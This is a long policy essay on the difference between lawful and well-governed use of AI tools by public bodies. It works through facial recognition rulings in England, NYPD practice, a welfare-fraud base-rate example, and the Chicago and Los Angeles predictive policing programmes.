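# The gap between lawful deployment and governed deployment of AI tools

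## What a lawful deployment leaves undecided

Police forces, welfare agencies and employers use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to help decide whom to investigate, whose payments to stop and whom to interview. The law determines whether an organisation may use such a tool at all, but the organisation itself mostly decides how its staff use it from day to day. This includes who may run a search, what they must learn first, what may happen to a person because of a result, and who corrects mistakes. An organisation can settle the legal question and start using the tool with very little of this decided.

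A deployment of an AI tool is lawful if it breaks no law in force at the time. It is governed if the organisation applies five controls in practice: a use policy, training, limits, monitoring and correction. A published policy that staff ignore is therefore not enough. Neither condition guarantees the other. A police force with excellent internal rules but no legal power to hold the photographs it searches has a governed but unlawful deployment. If a force has that power but never sets any rules, its deployment is lawful but ungoverned.

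The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool, not the company that built it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to risk, draws much the same line. Its text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority" for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. One body can be both. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, gives the example of a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The bank controls how the chatbot responds and is probably the deployer, while the customer typing questions is not.

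Much of a tool's danger depends on the deployer. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026), a paper on how information flows between the people around an AI system, argues that risks, fallback procedures and chains of accountability depend on where the system is used, so the same software can carry quite different risks in two offices. The AI Act applies its high-risk label to the system, and the paper proposes adding a second classification on the deployer's side.

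### Four kinds of tool

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to forecast where crime is likely next, or ranks people by how likely they are to be involved in violence. Welfare fraud scoring compares a claim with patterns in earlier cases, or with other government records, and produces a score that the agency can use to choose whom to investigate. Hiring tools filter or rank applicants from their CVs, test answers or recorded interviews, so that a recruiter reads fewer applications. Facial recognition measures how closely one image of a face resembles others. Live systems compare people passing a camera with a watchlist, while retrospective systems compare a stored image with a database.

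The New York City Police Department (NYPD) uses only the retrospective kind, and its published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), sets out the steps. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's security camera. The software compares it with the department's arrest and parole photographs and returns a pool of possible matches, which trained staff then compare with the picture by eye, feature by feature. The software's output is an estimate of resemblance, just as a fraud score is an estimate about a claim, and the organisation decides separately what to do to a person on the basis of that estimate.

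### What general law settles

Any public body that uses one of these tools needs a legal basis, meaning a statute, power or exemption that permits it to use the tool or process the data. Private companies also need one to process personal data under European data protection law. Once the basis exists, the legal inquiry often ends. The NYPD does not seek court authorisation before a facial recognition search, arguing that it obtained the images lawfully. British police have no dedicated statute for facial recognition and rely on their own policies, as Ball reports in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute* (2026).

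Discrimination law forbids employers and agencies to treat people worse because of race, sex and other protected characteristics. In many countries it also covers neutral-looking practices that fall harder on one group without good reason, so an employer can break it with a hiring tool that nobody meant to be unfair. It rarely specifies which error rates the employer should measure, how big a difference is tolerable, or how often to check. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) make a similar complaint about AI regulation in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, writing that evaluators must break "accuracy" and "fairness" down into things they can measure, with limited guidance on how. They work for a firm that sells audits and stand to gain from the gap, but it is easy to confirm by reading the provisions.

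Data protection law imposes duties about purpose, accuracy and security. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A deployer can avoid that restriction by giving a human a real say in the decision. The deployer still largely decides how long that person spends on each case and what evidence they see besides the score.

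Fair procedure covers notice, reasons and a chance to answer. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it ends a person's welfare payments. The ruling protects people when an agency acts against them, but it has little bearing on whom the agency chooses to investigate or how much weight a caseworker gives to an AI tool's score.

When a use of facial recognition has not been foreseen or provided for, the NYPD's policy has three senior officials decide whether it is "appropriate and lawful". General law can determine whether the use is lawful, but whether it is appropriate is a governance question, and for these uses the NYPD decides it case by case.

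### The five controls

A use policy is a written rule for one tool, setting out its purpose, its forbidden uses and its permitted users. The NYPD authorises six uses of facial recognition. Staff may try to identify someone they have a basis to link to a crime; a missing person, victim or witness; a dead person; someone unable to identify themselves; or a person under arrest without valid identification. They may also use it against an imminent threat to public health or safety. They may not compare a picture with photographs from outside the department's own collection unless senior officials approve it in a specific case. Under the 2023 version, any one of three officials could approve; the 2026 version replaces "or" with "and", so read literally it requires all three. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents New Yorkers who cannot afford a lawyer, complained to the city about searches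 that went beyond this restriction.

Training is an easy control to put off. The US Government Accountability Office's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven federal law enforcement agencies. All seven had started using commercial or nonprofit facial recognition services without requiring any training, and the six with usable data ran about 60,000 searches with no such requirement in place. At the FBI, 10 of the 196 staff with access to one service had completed a training course. FBI officials had told colleagues that certain staff had to take the course, but the bureau only recommended it. A binding requirement followed in December 2023.

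Limits cover who can see a tool's output and what staff may do to a person because of it. In New York, only trained facial recognition investigators can run the software. A possible match goes to the investigator's colleagues for peer review and then to a supervisor. The report that reaches the detective carries a notice that the match alone does not justify an arrest or a warrant.

Monitoring means regularly checking a tool's accuracy and how staff use it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wants every police force to test routinely for bias, whether it comes from the design, the training data or the watchlist. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Home Office identified historic bias in the algorithm behind retrospective searches of the Police National Database. US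 Customs and Border Protection, one of GAO's seven agencies, did not even know how much its staff used the two services it had. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), a paper proposing continuous monitoring of language models, describes the general problem as an unmeasured gap between the compliance an organisation declares at launch and its compliance in use.

Correction requires both a way for an affected person to get an error fixed and a named official who can stop the tool. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a guide for organisations outside the EU, recommends a named owner for each important system and lists "Who can suspend use?" among the minimum questions. Giving affected people a way to get errors fixed is harder. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after using facial recognition in a public lewdness investigation, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition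 practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall and says the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. He spent two days in custody, and the case was later dismissed. His lawyer says prosecutors had continued it after the defence told them of evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

Outside policing, Warwick Business School recommends nearly the same controls to companies as ordinary good practice: define which data staff may use, train staff before launch, assign a human owner and review the results. It adds that too many firms buy a tool first and ask later whether it is safe.

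### One tool under two policies

Suppose 1,000 of a welfare agency's 100,000 claimants have false claims. The agency buys a tool that flags 80% of the false claims and 5% of the rest. The tool correctly flags 800 people. It also flags 5% of the other 99,000, which produces 4,950 false positives, or people flagged wrongly. About 14% of the 5,750 flags are correct.

The general formula for the share of flags that are right is

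(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of claims that are false, s the proportion of false claims that the tool flags, and f the proportion of honest claims that it flags. Here that is 0.008 / 0.0575. The low figure comes from p, since honest claimants outnumber the others by 99 to 1 and a small error rate on a very large group produces a lot of people. If 10% of claims were false, the same tool would be right in 64% of its flags. The supplier, meanwhile, could truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate, because it sorts 94,850 of the 100,000 claimants correctly.

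Now assume the law allows the agency either of two use policies. Under the first, a flag suspends payment immediately. Under the second, a caseworker checks each flag before any payment is suspended and clears 90% of the wrong flags. The table also includes a less careful version of this check. All its figures assume that caseworkers never clear a false claim.

| Use policy | Cases checked | People wrongly suspended | Share of suspensions that are right |
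|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend on a flag | 0 | 4,950 | 14% |
| Check first, clearing 90% of wrong flags | 5,750 | 495 | 62% |
| Check first, clearing 50% of wrong flags | 5,750 | 2,475 | 24% |

The software is the same in all three rows. At half an hour per case, the check takes 2,875 hours, less than two full-time posts for a year, and it protects up to 4,455 people from wrongful suspension.

The other controls matter here too. Whether the agency ends up in the second row or the third depends on its caseworkers. They may lack the training to spot a wrong flag, or they may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should lead them to reject it. Without monitoring, an agency that suspends payments on a flag cannot tell which 800 of its 5,750 suspensions were right. Even the careful version leaves 495 people without money they are owed. They lose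 2,970 weeks of payments in total if the agency takes six weeks to correct an error, and 495 if it takes one.

### Where the boundary blurs

The assumption that the law allows either policy does not hold everywhere. *Goldberg* would probably rule out suspension based on a flag in the United States, and some laws require the controls. Under the AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers of high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on a retrospective facial recognition match. The article still leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out oversight.

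Whether a deployment is lawful also depends on the date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), from the law firm, reports that an amendment has moved the start of the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A European deployer with no trained overseer may therefore comply with the act today and breach it a year from now without changing anything. British law may change too. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the government has promised a statutory framework and a single regulator for police facial recognition. PROBabLE Futures (2026), a research project on AI in policing, wants specified uses to be a criminal offence unless police keep within the regulator's limits.

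Older law can also reach further than deployers expect. Courts have sometimes treated a missing or vague policy as itself a breach of law. Some of the best-known harms were also plainly illegal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, had no lawful basis for calculating welfare debts by averaging people's annual income. Such cases are evidence of what happens without controls, but weak evidence about the gap between lawful and governed use, because obeying the law would have prevented the harm.

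### The questions for each case

Four questions apply to every case that follows.

1. What did the law in force at the time allow, including anything a court later found it to have required?
2. Which of the five controls were missing in practice?
3. What harm followed, and to how many people?
4. Would the missing controls have prevented it?

The fourth is the hardest, and Williams's arrest shows why. The NYPD needed no court order for its search. In November 2026 the city's inspector general for the police found that the department largely complies with the local law requiring it to publish its surveillance policies, but also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. Williams spent two days in custody and faced a criminal charge, although the department already had a written rule against arresting anyone on a facial recognition match alone. The department states in its policy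 that it has never made such an arrest, while the Legal Aid Society counts seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. The department's statement and the Legal Aid Society's count can both be true, because the policy leaves it to the assigned investigator to establish probable cause with "other corroborating evidence" and does not define how strong that evidence must be. Another written rule of the same kind would probably not have helped Williams, but a supervisor with the duty to compare his height with the suspect's might have.

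## Court rulings on police facial recognition

In England, a police force's written policy can determine whether its use of live facial recognition is lawful. Judges have ruled on such policies in two major cases, which South Wales Police lost in 2020 and the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, won in 2026. The software worked in much the same way in both cases, and by the final rulings neither side disputed that police have the power to use it. The main difference was the rules each force had written for its officers.

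### The two claims

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully (*R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*, 2020). Edward Bridges had been in Cardiff in December 2017 and March 2018 while police were scanning faces there, though he was not on the watchlist and no officer stopped him (Deka Chambers, *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable South Wales Police*, 2020). Backed by the campaign group Liberty, he sued, lost in the High Court in 2019, and then won on appeal on three of five grounds (Deka Chambers, *Judgment in Bridges*, 2020). The court found that the force's use of the technology was not "in accordance with the law" and that the force had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people whose data it processes. It also found that the force had not complied with the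 public sector equality duty, which obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and other groups (Tomlinson, *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, 2020).

Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers for a group that works with young people affected by street violence, walked past police cameras near London Bridge on 23 February 2024. The software matched his face to an image of his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. Officers doubted they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. Silkie Carlo, director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, saw it happen, and she and Thompson sued in May 2024.

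The Met had decided in March to review its policy. It now accepted that parts were unclear and published a replacement on 11 September 2024. The claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy under a settlement that included a payment to Thompson, and challenged the new one instead. High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) dismissed that claim in April 2026 in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*.

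### The quality-of-law test

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law", which judges take to require both a legal power and rules of a certain quality governing that power. Holgate and Farbey, drawing on *Bridges* and older cases, apply this test in steps.

1. Is there an interference? Photographing someone in a public street is not one. Live facial recognition is, because the software extracts biometric data that identify the person, even if it deletes the data almost at once.
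2. Does the measure have a basis in domestic law? Here it does. The police have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, which lets them collect and use images. They would need a statute for physically intrusive methods such as taking fingerprints.
3. Are the rules accessible? The force must publish them, and people must be able to understand them.
4. Are the rules foreseeable? People must be able to tell in what circumstances, and on what conditions, the police may use the power. The rules fail if their scope is "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it".

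A broad power can still pass the fourth step. The judges compared two stop-and-search cases. In *Gillan* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British counter-terrorism power that let officers stop people on a hunch, without suspecting them of anything. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld a power to search for weapons because the police had to have evidence for using it, set an area and a time limit, and record their reasons in writing.

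The rules governing a police power need not be in a statute. A force's own policy can count if it operates within a framework of law and there is an effective way to enforce it. The more intrusive the power, the more precise the rules must be. The Court of Appeal considered live facial recognition less intrusive than keeping DNA samples but more intrusive than keeping ordinary police photographs, because it is new, automated and processes sensitive data about crowds of people who are of no interest to the police. Data protection law and the national code on surveillance cameras were therefore not precise enough, so South Wales Police had to supply the missing detail in its own policies, which it had not done.

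A court considers whether a measure is proportionate only if the measure passes this test. A measure is proportionate if what it achieves justifies the interference.

### What the two forces had written

| | South Wales Police, in *Bridges* | Metropolitan Police, from September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Any proper law enforcement purpose | Three use cases: crime or missing-person hotspots; protecting events and critical infrastructure; specific intelligence about a sought person |
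| Watchlist | Suspects, people wanted on a warrant, vulnerable people, and "other persons where intelligence is required" | Listed categories for each use case, mostly based on suspected offences or court orders |
| Location | No criteria | At a hotspot or on access routes within about 300 metres, with similar limits for events and infrastructure, or where intelligence places the person |

The Met's officers must also apply in writing for each deployment. An authorising officer then assesses whether the deployment is likely to achieve its objective, whether a less intrusive method would be enough, and whether it strikes a fair balance with the rights of the people it affects. The officer must refuse if the deployment fails this assessment. Hospitals, schools and places of worship count as sensitive locations. A named commander can stop a deployment while it is under way. Holgate and Farbey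 considered this very different from *Bridges*, and said the claimants had not suggested any specific missing safeguard.

The claimants mainly attacked the hotspot rule. The Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner, and scores them on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful those crimes were, and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon qualifies as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for its police command area. The definition can cover from 25% to 50% of the map, depending on how much those two top quarters overlap. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research who gave evidence for the claimants, estimated that 47% of London could be a hotspot and that including access routes brought the total to 85%. Counting only roads and paths, he got 62%. In the Met's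 own model, hotspots covered 25% of London, and the parts of them where it could physically use cameras covered 7.6%.

The judges refused to admit Utley's reports because they saw no inherent link between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. That is correct under the test, since a rule that covers most of a city is still a rule, but it also allows a force to pass with very broad criteria if it writes them clearly.

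The judgment is weaker on watchlists. Police can list some categories of people, such as those wanted by the courts, without any connection to the place where the cameras are. The judges reasoned that adding such names made no difference to the rights of innocent passers-by. But the software compares each face with every entry, so a longer list makes a false match more likely. The judges' own summary of the accuracy tests includes the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 results for the Met's software, which showed about one false match in 60,000 faces with a watchlist of 1,000 names and one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000.

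### What the 2026 ruling did not test

Holgate and Farbey stressed that they were not judging the merits of the technology, which remain open to argument. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests and cites the Met's figure of a 10.5% fall in crime in the area from the previous year. This comparison does not show that the cameras caused the fall.

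The judges did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate, because the claimants did not argue that it was. They did have some of the relevant figures, from a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case. The statistician counted 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025. Police scanned about 1.7 million faces against watchlists averaging 15,537 names, and identified an average of 0.06% of the people on the list. Each deployment therefore averaged about 13,000 faces scanned and nine people identified. To rule on proportionality, the judges would have had to decide whether nine identifications were enough to justify scanning that many faces.

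The equality duty, on which South Wales Police had lost, was not part of the claim. The claimants did suggest that the Met might deploy disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live, but the judges found the point "no more than faintly asserted". William Page of Birmingham Law School, writing on the legal blog Inforrm, calls this a missed opportunity. The claimants did not dispute the laboratory's finding of no statistically significant difference in error rates by race or gender, but error rates do not measure which neighbourhoods the police choose.

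The judges also did not examine how officers applied the policy. Records from 2023 and 2024 included watchlists of identical size, each with 10,000 or more names, at different places. The judges agreed that the Met may have used the same list twice, which would be hard to reconcile with building a list for each deployment. They said this concerned the policy's application and not its quality as law, and they treated Carlo's evidence about inadequate warning signs the same way. The ruling therefore establishes that the Met's use policy is lawful but leaves open whether its officers follow it.

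The judges also did not rule on the policy in force when officers stopped Thompson, because the settlement had removed it from the case.

### Would the new policy have protected Thompson?

Under the 2024 policy, the Met could still have put Thompson's brother on a hotspot watchlist as someone wanted by a court. A higher similarity threshold might have made more difference. The software issues an alert when two faces score above the threshold, which the Met raised in July 2024 from 0.6 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. From January to early September 2024, 2.1% of alerts were false. None of the 453 alerts in the rest of the year was false. Over the next nine months or so there were 12 false alerts, and officers did not approach the person in four of those cases. The higher threshold is a more likely cause of the improvement than the new policy, which has little to do with how faces are compared. The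 judgment does not give Thompson's score, so it is unclear whether the higher threshold would have prevented the match with his brother.

The policy's rules on alerts are more relevant to what went wrong. Officers must check each alert before acting, and should not treat an alert alone as sufficient grounds for an arrest or detention. However, the policy also says officers are generally expected to speak to the person, so Thompson would probably still have faced questions. An officer who followed the policy would have had little basis for threatening to arrest a man he already doubted was the suspect. As with the NYPD's rule in Williams's case, the protection depends on what the officer does in the street. The judgment describes no way for someone in Thompson's position to get the error corrected.

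In Bridges's case, by contrast, the force had acted unlawfully, but the Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible and rejected his proportionality argument.

### Is existing law enough?

There is a good case for enforcing England's existing law rather than adding to it. Bridges won using the Human Rights Act, data protection law and the equality duty, none of which Parliament wrote specifically for facial recognition. The quality-of-law test requires more precise rules for more intrusive technology, so judges can respond to a new tool without waiting for new legislation. Forces can still write rules that suit their own areas. The Met's 2024 policy fills both gaps the Court of Appeal found in South Wales, and the data protection regulator can audit forces between lawsuits. Officers who ignore existing binding rules may also ignore a new statute.

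The first difficulty is that rulings come late. The judgment in *Bridges* came 32 months after police first scanned Bridges's face, and it did not fix other forces' policies. In early 2024, more than three years after that judgment, the Met was still using a policy that it later admitted was unclear in places. Thompson waited 26 months for a judgment, which concerned a different policy from the one in force when he was stopped.

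Courts also rule only on the questions claimants raise. Holgate and Farbey excluded two of Carlo's statements and Utley's reports because judicial review resolves points of law, and much of this evidence concerned how the police operate. This rule is sensible for a court, but it makes lawsuits a poor substitute for monitoring.

The quality-of-law test applies only where a public authority interferes with a Convention right. A shop that runs the same software must obey data protection law, but the test does not apply to it. Police tools that take no biometric data may also fall outside the test. For example, it is doubtful that anyone could show that a forecast interferes with their private life if it only leads police to patrol their street more often.

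On this evidence, existing law was effective at getting a use policy written but much less effective at checking what happened afterwards. The strongest argument for relying on existing law is that a statute would also need someone to enforce it.

### The appeal and the planned statute

Thompson has said he intends to appeal, according to Inforrm, but no hearing appears to have taken place by early December 2026. The government has meanwhile decided to legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) reports public support for specific legislation in a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In its 4 November announcement, the Home Office called the current legal requirements a "vast patchwork". It plans a statutory code of practice, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction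 to stop a force from using the technology.

The government also plans a law that would let police use facial recognition only where officers believe that wanted people could be present. Bridges's lawyers had asked for a stricter test, a reasonable suspicion or real probability that the people sought might be there, but the courts held that the technology could be lawful without it. The government's test may not restrict police much, because with 15,000 names on a watchlist, an officer could believe that a wanted person might be present almost anywhere in central London.

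William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also listed what it leaves undecided, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality, which safeguards will go in the statute and which in the code, and whether the watchdog will have enough money. He had seen practices differ between forces at recent deployments. The Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, had not reached Parliament when he wrote on 17 November. On 25 November the Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that MPs would examine technology in policing more broadly.

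The Met plans to expand its use of live facial recognition without waiting for legislation. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reported in June that the force would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, while Big Brother Watch urged it to stop until Parliament had legislated. More than 470,000 people had passed such cameras in the Croydon pilot. When the claimants raised permanent cameras in court, the judges declined to consider them, saying this would involve speculation.

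## Case histories of predictive policing in Chicago and Los Angeles

Los Angeles police started two forecasting programmes in 2011, and in 2012 Chicago police began ranking people by their risk of being involved in a shooting. The law placed few specific limits on how either department used these tools. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation of the Chicago programme by the US policy research organisation RAND, noted that no judge had yet reviewed the use of predictions to pick out people for extra police attention. The closest scrutiny came from inspectors general, who investigate public bodies on a city's behalf, but only after the programmes had run for years.

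### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of Chicago's model with $3.8 million in federal grants. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List. The first version used only two facts about each person with an arrest record: how many people arrested with them had later become homicide victims, and how many later victims were one step further away, arrested with one of their co-arrestees. Recent links counted for more, and each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the last.

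The fifth version of the model used eight facts, including a person's age at their latest arrest, whether anyone had shot them, their arrests for violence, weapons and drugs, and whether police recorded them as a gang member. Younger people scored higher. The score estimated the chance that someone would be a "party to violence" within 18 months, meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting, without distinguishing between the two.

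The most detailed account of how police used the risk scores is the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020). Everyone arrested in the four years before the calculation received a score, even if the arrest was for speeding and they had no history of violence. Gunshot victims with no arrests did not receive one. By July 2018, 399,412 people had scores.

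The department did not update those scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so they did not reflect anything people had done, or stopped doing, for almost two and a half years. Because each score was an 18-month forecast, the whole list had expired by about February 2018, but officers kept using it for nearly another year.

Every sworn officer could look up a score. From March 2015 officers also wrote scores into arrest reports, which other agencies could read. The county sheriff's office had been receiving scores under a 2015 agreement, prosecutors sometimes received records that included defendants' scores, and police emails to the mayor's office sometimes mentioned whether the people in a shooting had one. Senior staff nonetheless told the inspectors that no outside agency had access to the scores. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the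 information. The police department did not monitor how the scores were used inside or outside the department.

The only training material for commanders described the third version of the model, including a factor that the fifth version no longer used. Two commanders did not know of any formal training. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. In the department's data, 16.3% were confirmed members. An officer who believed either estimate would have read any score as evidence of gang involvement, when for most people it was evidence only of an arrest.

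Officers used the list to help choose people for "custom notifications", in which the department contacted those it considered at risk and offered to connect them with social services. Under the department's orders, a person who had received one could face harsher charging decisions if police arrested them again. District commanders could also use a person's score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution. The model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction, so an acquitted person kept the points. According to the R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours limited government, police visited and warned Robert McDaniel, a Chicago man with a limited criminal record, because the algorithm had flagged him.

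The inspector general criticized how the department managed the scores, not whether their use was legal, so Chicago is a fairly clear case of lawful but ungoverned use. Written directives covered some uses, but no single policy set out what the scores were for, and there was almost no training, limits or monitoring. The inspectors described no way for a person to challenge a score. Proper controls would probably have prevented the stale scores, the leak to other agencies and the confusion about gangs. They would have done less about the model's use of arrests that never led to convictions, because that was a fault in its design. A correction process could have removed such an arrest from a person's record, but only if the person knew about the score and complained.

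In August 2019, the department had still not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the university. It shut the programme down on 1 November that year.

### Operation LASER

The Los Angeles programme was called Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, or LASER. Its designers compared removing violent offenders to removing tumours with laser surgery. It began in one of the police department's 21 geographic divisions in September 2011 and had reached 16 by 2018. One part directed patrols to places with a history of gun crime, and the other, the Chronic Offender Program, drew up a list of people in each division.

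Analysts read arrest reports and officers' street interview cards, looked for people linked to violence or guns, and gave each person points. The score was the sum of those points and required no machine learning.

| Factor | Original points | Points from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each gun incident in the last two years |
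| Violence | 5 for any violent crime on record | 5 for each violent crime arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" | 1 for each in the last two years | 1 for each in the last two years |

The 12 people with the most points in each division went on its active list. Under either version, a gang member on probation with nine police contacts would have 19 points. Someone whose only points came from one recent arrest for a violent crime involving a gun would have 10. Each new contact could move a listed person higher, and the department encouraged officers to seek listed people out.

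The software then produced a bulletin for officers with the person's photograph, address, vehicles and arrest history. In 2011 city lawyers approved adding a warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin did not justify a stop or an arrest without additional specific facts. This was sound legal advice, since US police need reasonable suspicion to detain someone.

The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that nine of the sixteen divisions that gave inspectors copies of their bulletins had used the approved format. One division's bulletins told officers to stop the person they described or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". A document on how to run the programme advised that stops should be "constitutional and legal", but only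 "in many situations".

Much of the programme depended on whoever was doing the work. The department had no formal order, only two short documents describing the programme. These did not define a violent crime, a "quality" contact or the use of a gun. They included no test for gang membership and no instructions for analysts on arrests that had not led to a conviction. Staff from another bureau trained each division in person at the start, but a new coordinator might learn the job only from the previous one.

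The inspectors visited eight divisions that had used the programme for more than two years. Two ignored the points system altogether. Five chose some people based on informal referrals from officers, and three included people whose only arrests were for property crime. Two did nothing about the people they had listed, while another told patrol officers to try to contact everyone on its list every day. The central database held 637 people, 112 of whom had zero points. Of the 255 with a detailed breakdown, 44% had at most one arrest for violent crime.

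The inspectors accepted that some divisions had good reasons to adapt the programme. A few had stopped handing out bulletins because residents objected. But if each division picks its own targets, the department cannot claim that the programme focuses on the most violent people in the city. Clear definitions and central checks would have caught most of these faults, including the 112 people with no points. The department suspended the list in August 2018, while the review was under way, and ended the programme in 2019.

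### PredPol

PredPol forecast crime by place. It marked boxes on a map, each about 150 metres across, where crime was most likely during the next shift, and used no information about named people. In Los Angeles officers went to the boxes when they were not answering calls, so that people would see them there. The model came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a time. For each box it estimates

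λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the expected rate of crime at time t, and μ is the box's steady background rate. The sum runs over the earlier crimes in the box, each at a time tᵢ. Each crime raises the rate immediately, and the increase fades at a speed set by ω. Each crime sets off θ further crimes on average, so if θ were 0.2, five burglaries would lead on average to one more. The software estimated these values from past crime reports, ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on the map.

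The Los Angeles department first used PredPol in 2011 and later made it available in every division, for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles. The department monitored its use of PredPol more closely than its use of the list of people, tracking police cars by satellite. In January 2019 its cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes. About 74% lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The most visited box, with 458 visits, contained a police building.

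The Los Angeles Police Department's two tracking systems disagreed. In 2018, they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours for one division, and 9 and 373 hours for another. The department collected a great deal of data about its patrols, but nobody had checked the data's accuracy. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General could not draw firm conclusions about whether PredPol reduced crime. The department stopped using PredPol in 2020.

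### Did the programmes reduce crime?

Three field studies tested tools of this kind. None is conclusive, and only one found a benefit over its full study period.

Saunders and colleagues studied the first Chicago list, which went to district commanders in March 2013 with 426 names. The department would not agree to choose people at random, so they built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one arrest link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They weighted this group to resemble the listed people in age, race, arrest history and previous contact with police. Over the next year, people on the list were neither more nor less likely to be shot or killed. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but the numbers were small, with nine people arrested from the list and five from the comparison group.

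Monthly homicides in Chicago fell after the police introduced the Strategic Subject List. Researchers found similar falls when they repeated their analysis with earlier, hypothetical start dates, so the decline had begun before the list.

Police explained the extra arrests by saying that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The first model had estimated who was likely to be killed, but officers were using it to identify possible shooters. A use policy that stated the list's purpose could have ruled this out, or at least required the department to decide whether to allow it.

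The Chicago Police Department (2016) replied that RAND had evaluated only the model's first few months and that this early version was "nothing like the one in current use". The point is fair, but neither RAND nor the department ever evaluated versions two to five. The model's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a later version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That would be a large improvement in forecasting, but it is not evidence of whether being on the list helped anyone.

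The police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a seven-month randomised trial in 2012, which RAND evaluated. The department's own statistical model predicted which blocks were likely to have a property crime in the next month. Three districts sent officers on overtime to those blocks, while three matched districts sent them to places where crimes had recently clustered. The trial found no statistically significant difference in property crime. With only six districts, it could have missed a modest effect.

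The Shreveport districts also failed to follow the plan. Commanders were supposed to meet every month to agree on tactics but never did. One command, which ran two of the three districts, used selected officers and a dedicated supervisor, and told its patrols not to answer routine calls. Property crime there fell by 35% compared with the control districts in the first four months. The third district's command accepted any volunteer, concentrated on drugs and truancy, and saw no significant change. Total officer time then dropped from 1,316 hours in July to 351 in December, and the early gain did not last. The 35% drop is encouraging, but it occurred under only one command during part of the trial, and the extra supervision may have contributed more to it than the maps did.

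The best result for prediction comes from *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), which tested the model behind PredPol. Two of the paper's seven authors co-founded the company, and five held stock in it. The study first compared the software's boxes with boxes chosen by police analysts, on days when patrols were not using them.

| Place | Share of crimes in the software's boxes | Share of crimes in the analysts' boxes |
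|---|---|---|
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Maidstone, England | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| Sevenoaks, England | 6.8% | 4.0% |

The software was clearly more accurate, although it still missed at least nine crimes in ten. In southwest Los Angeles, 46 crimes occurred in its predicted boxes over 117 days. With 40 boxes a day, that is about one crime for every hundred boxes.

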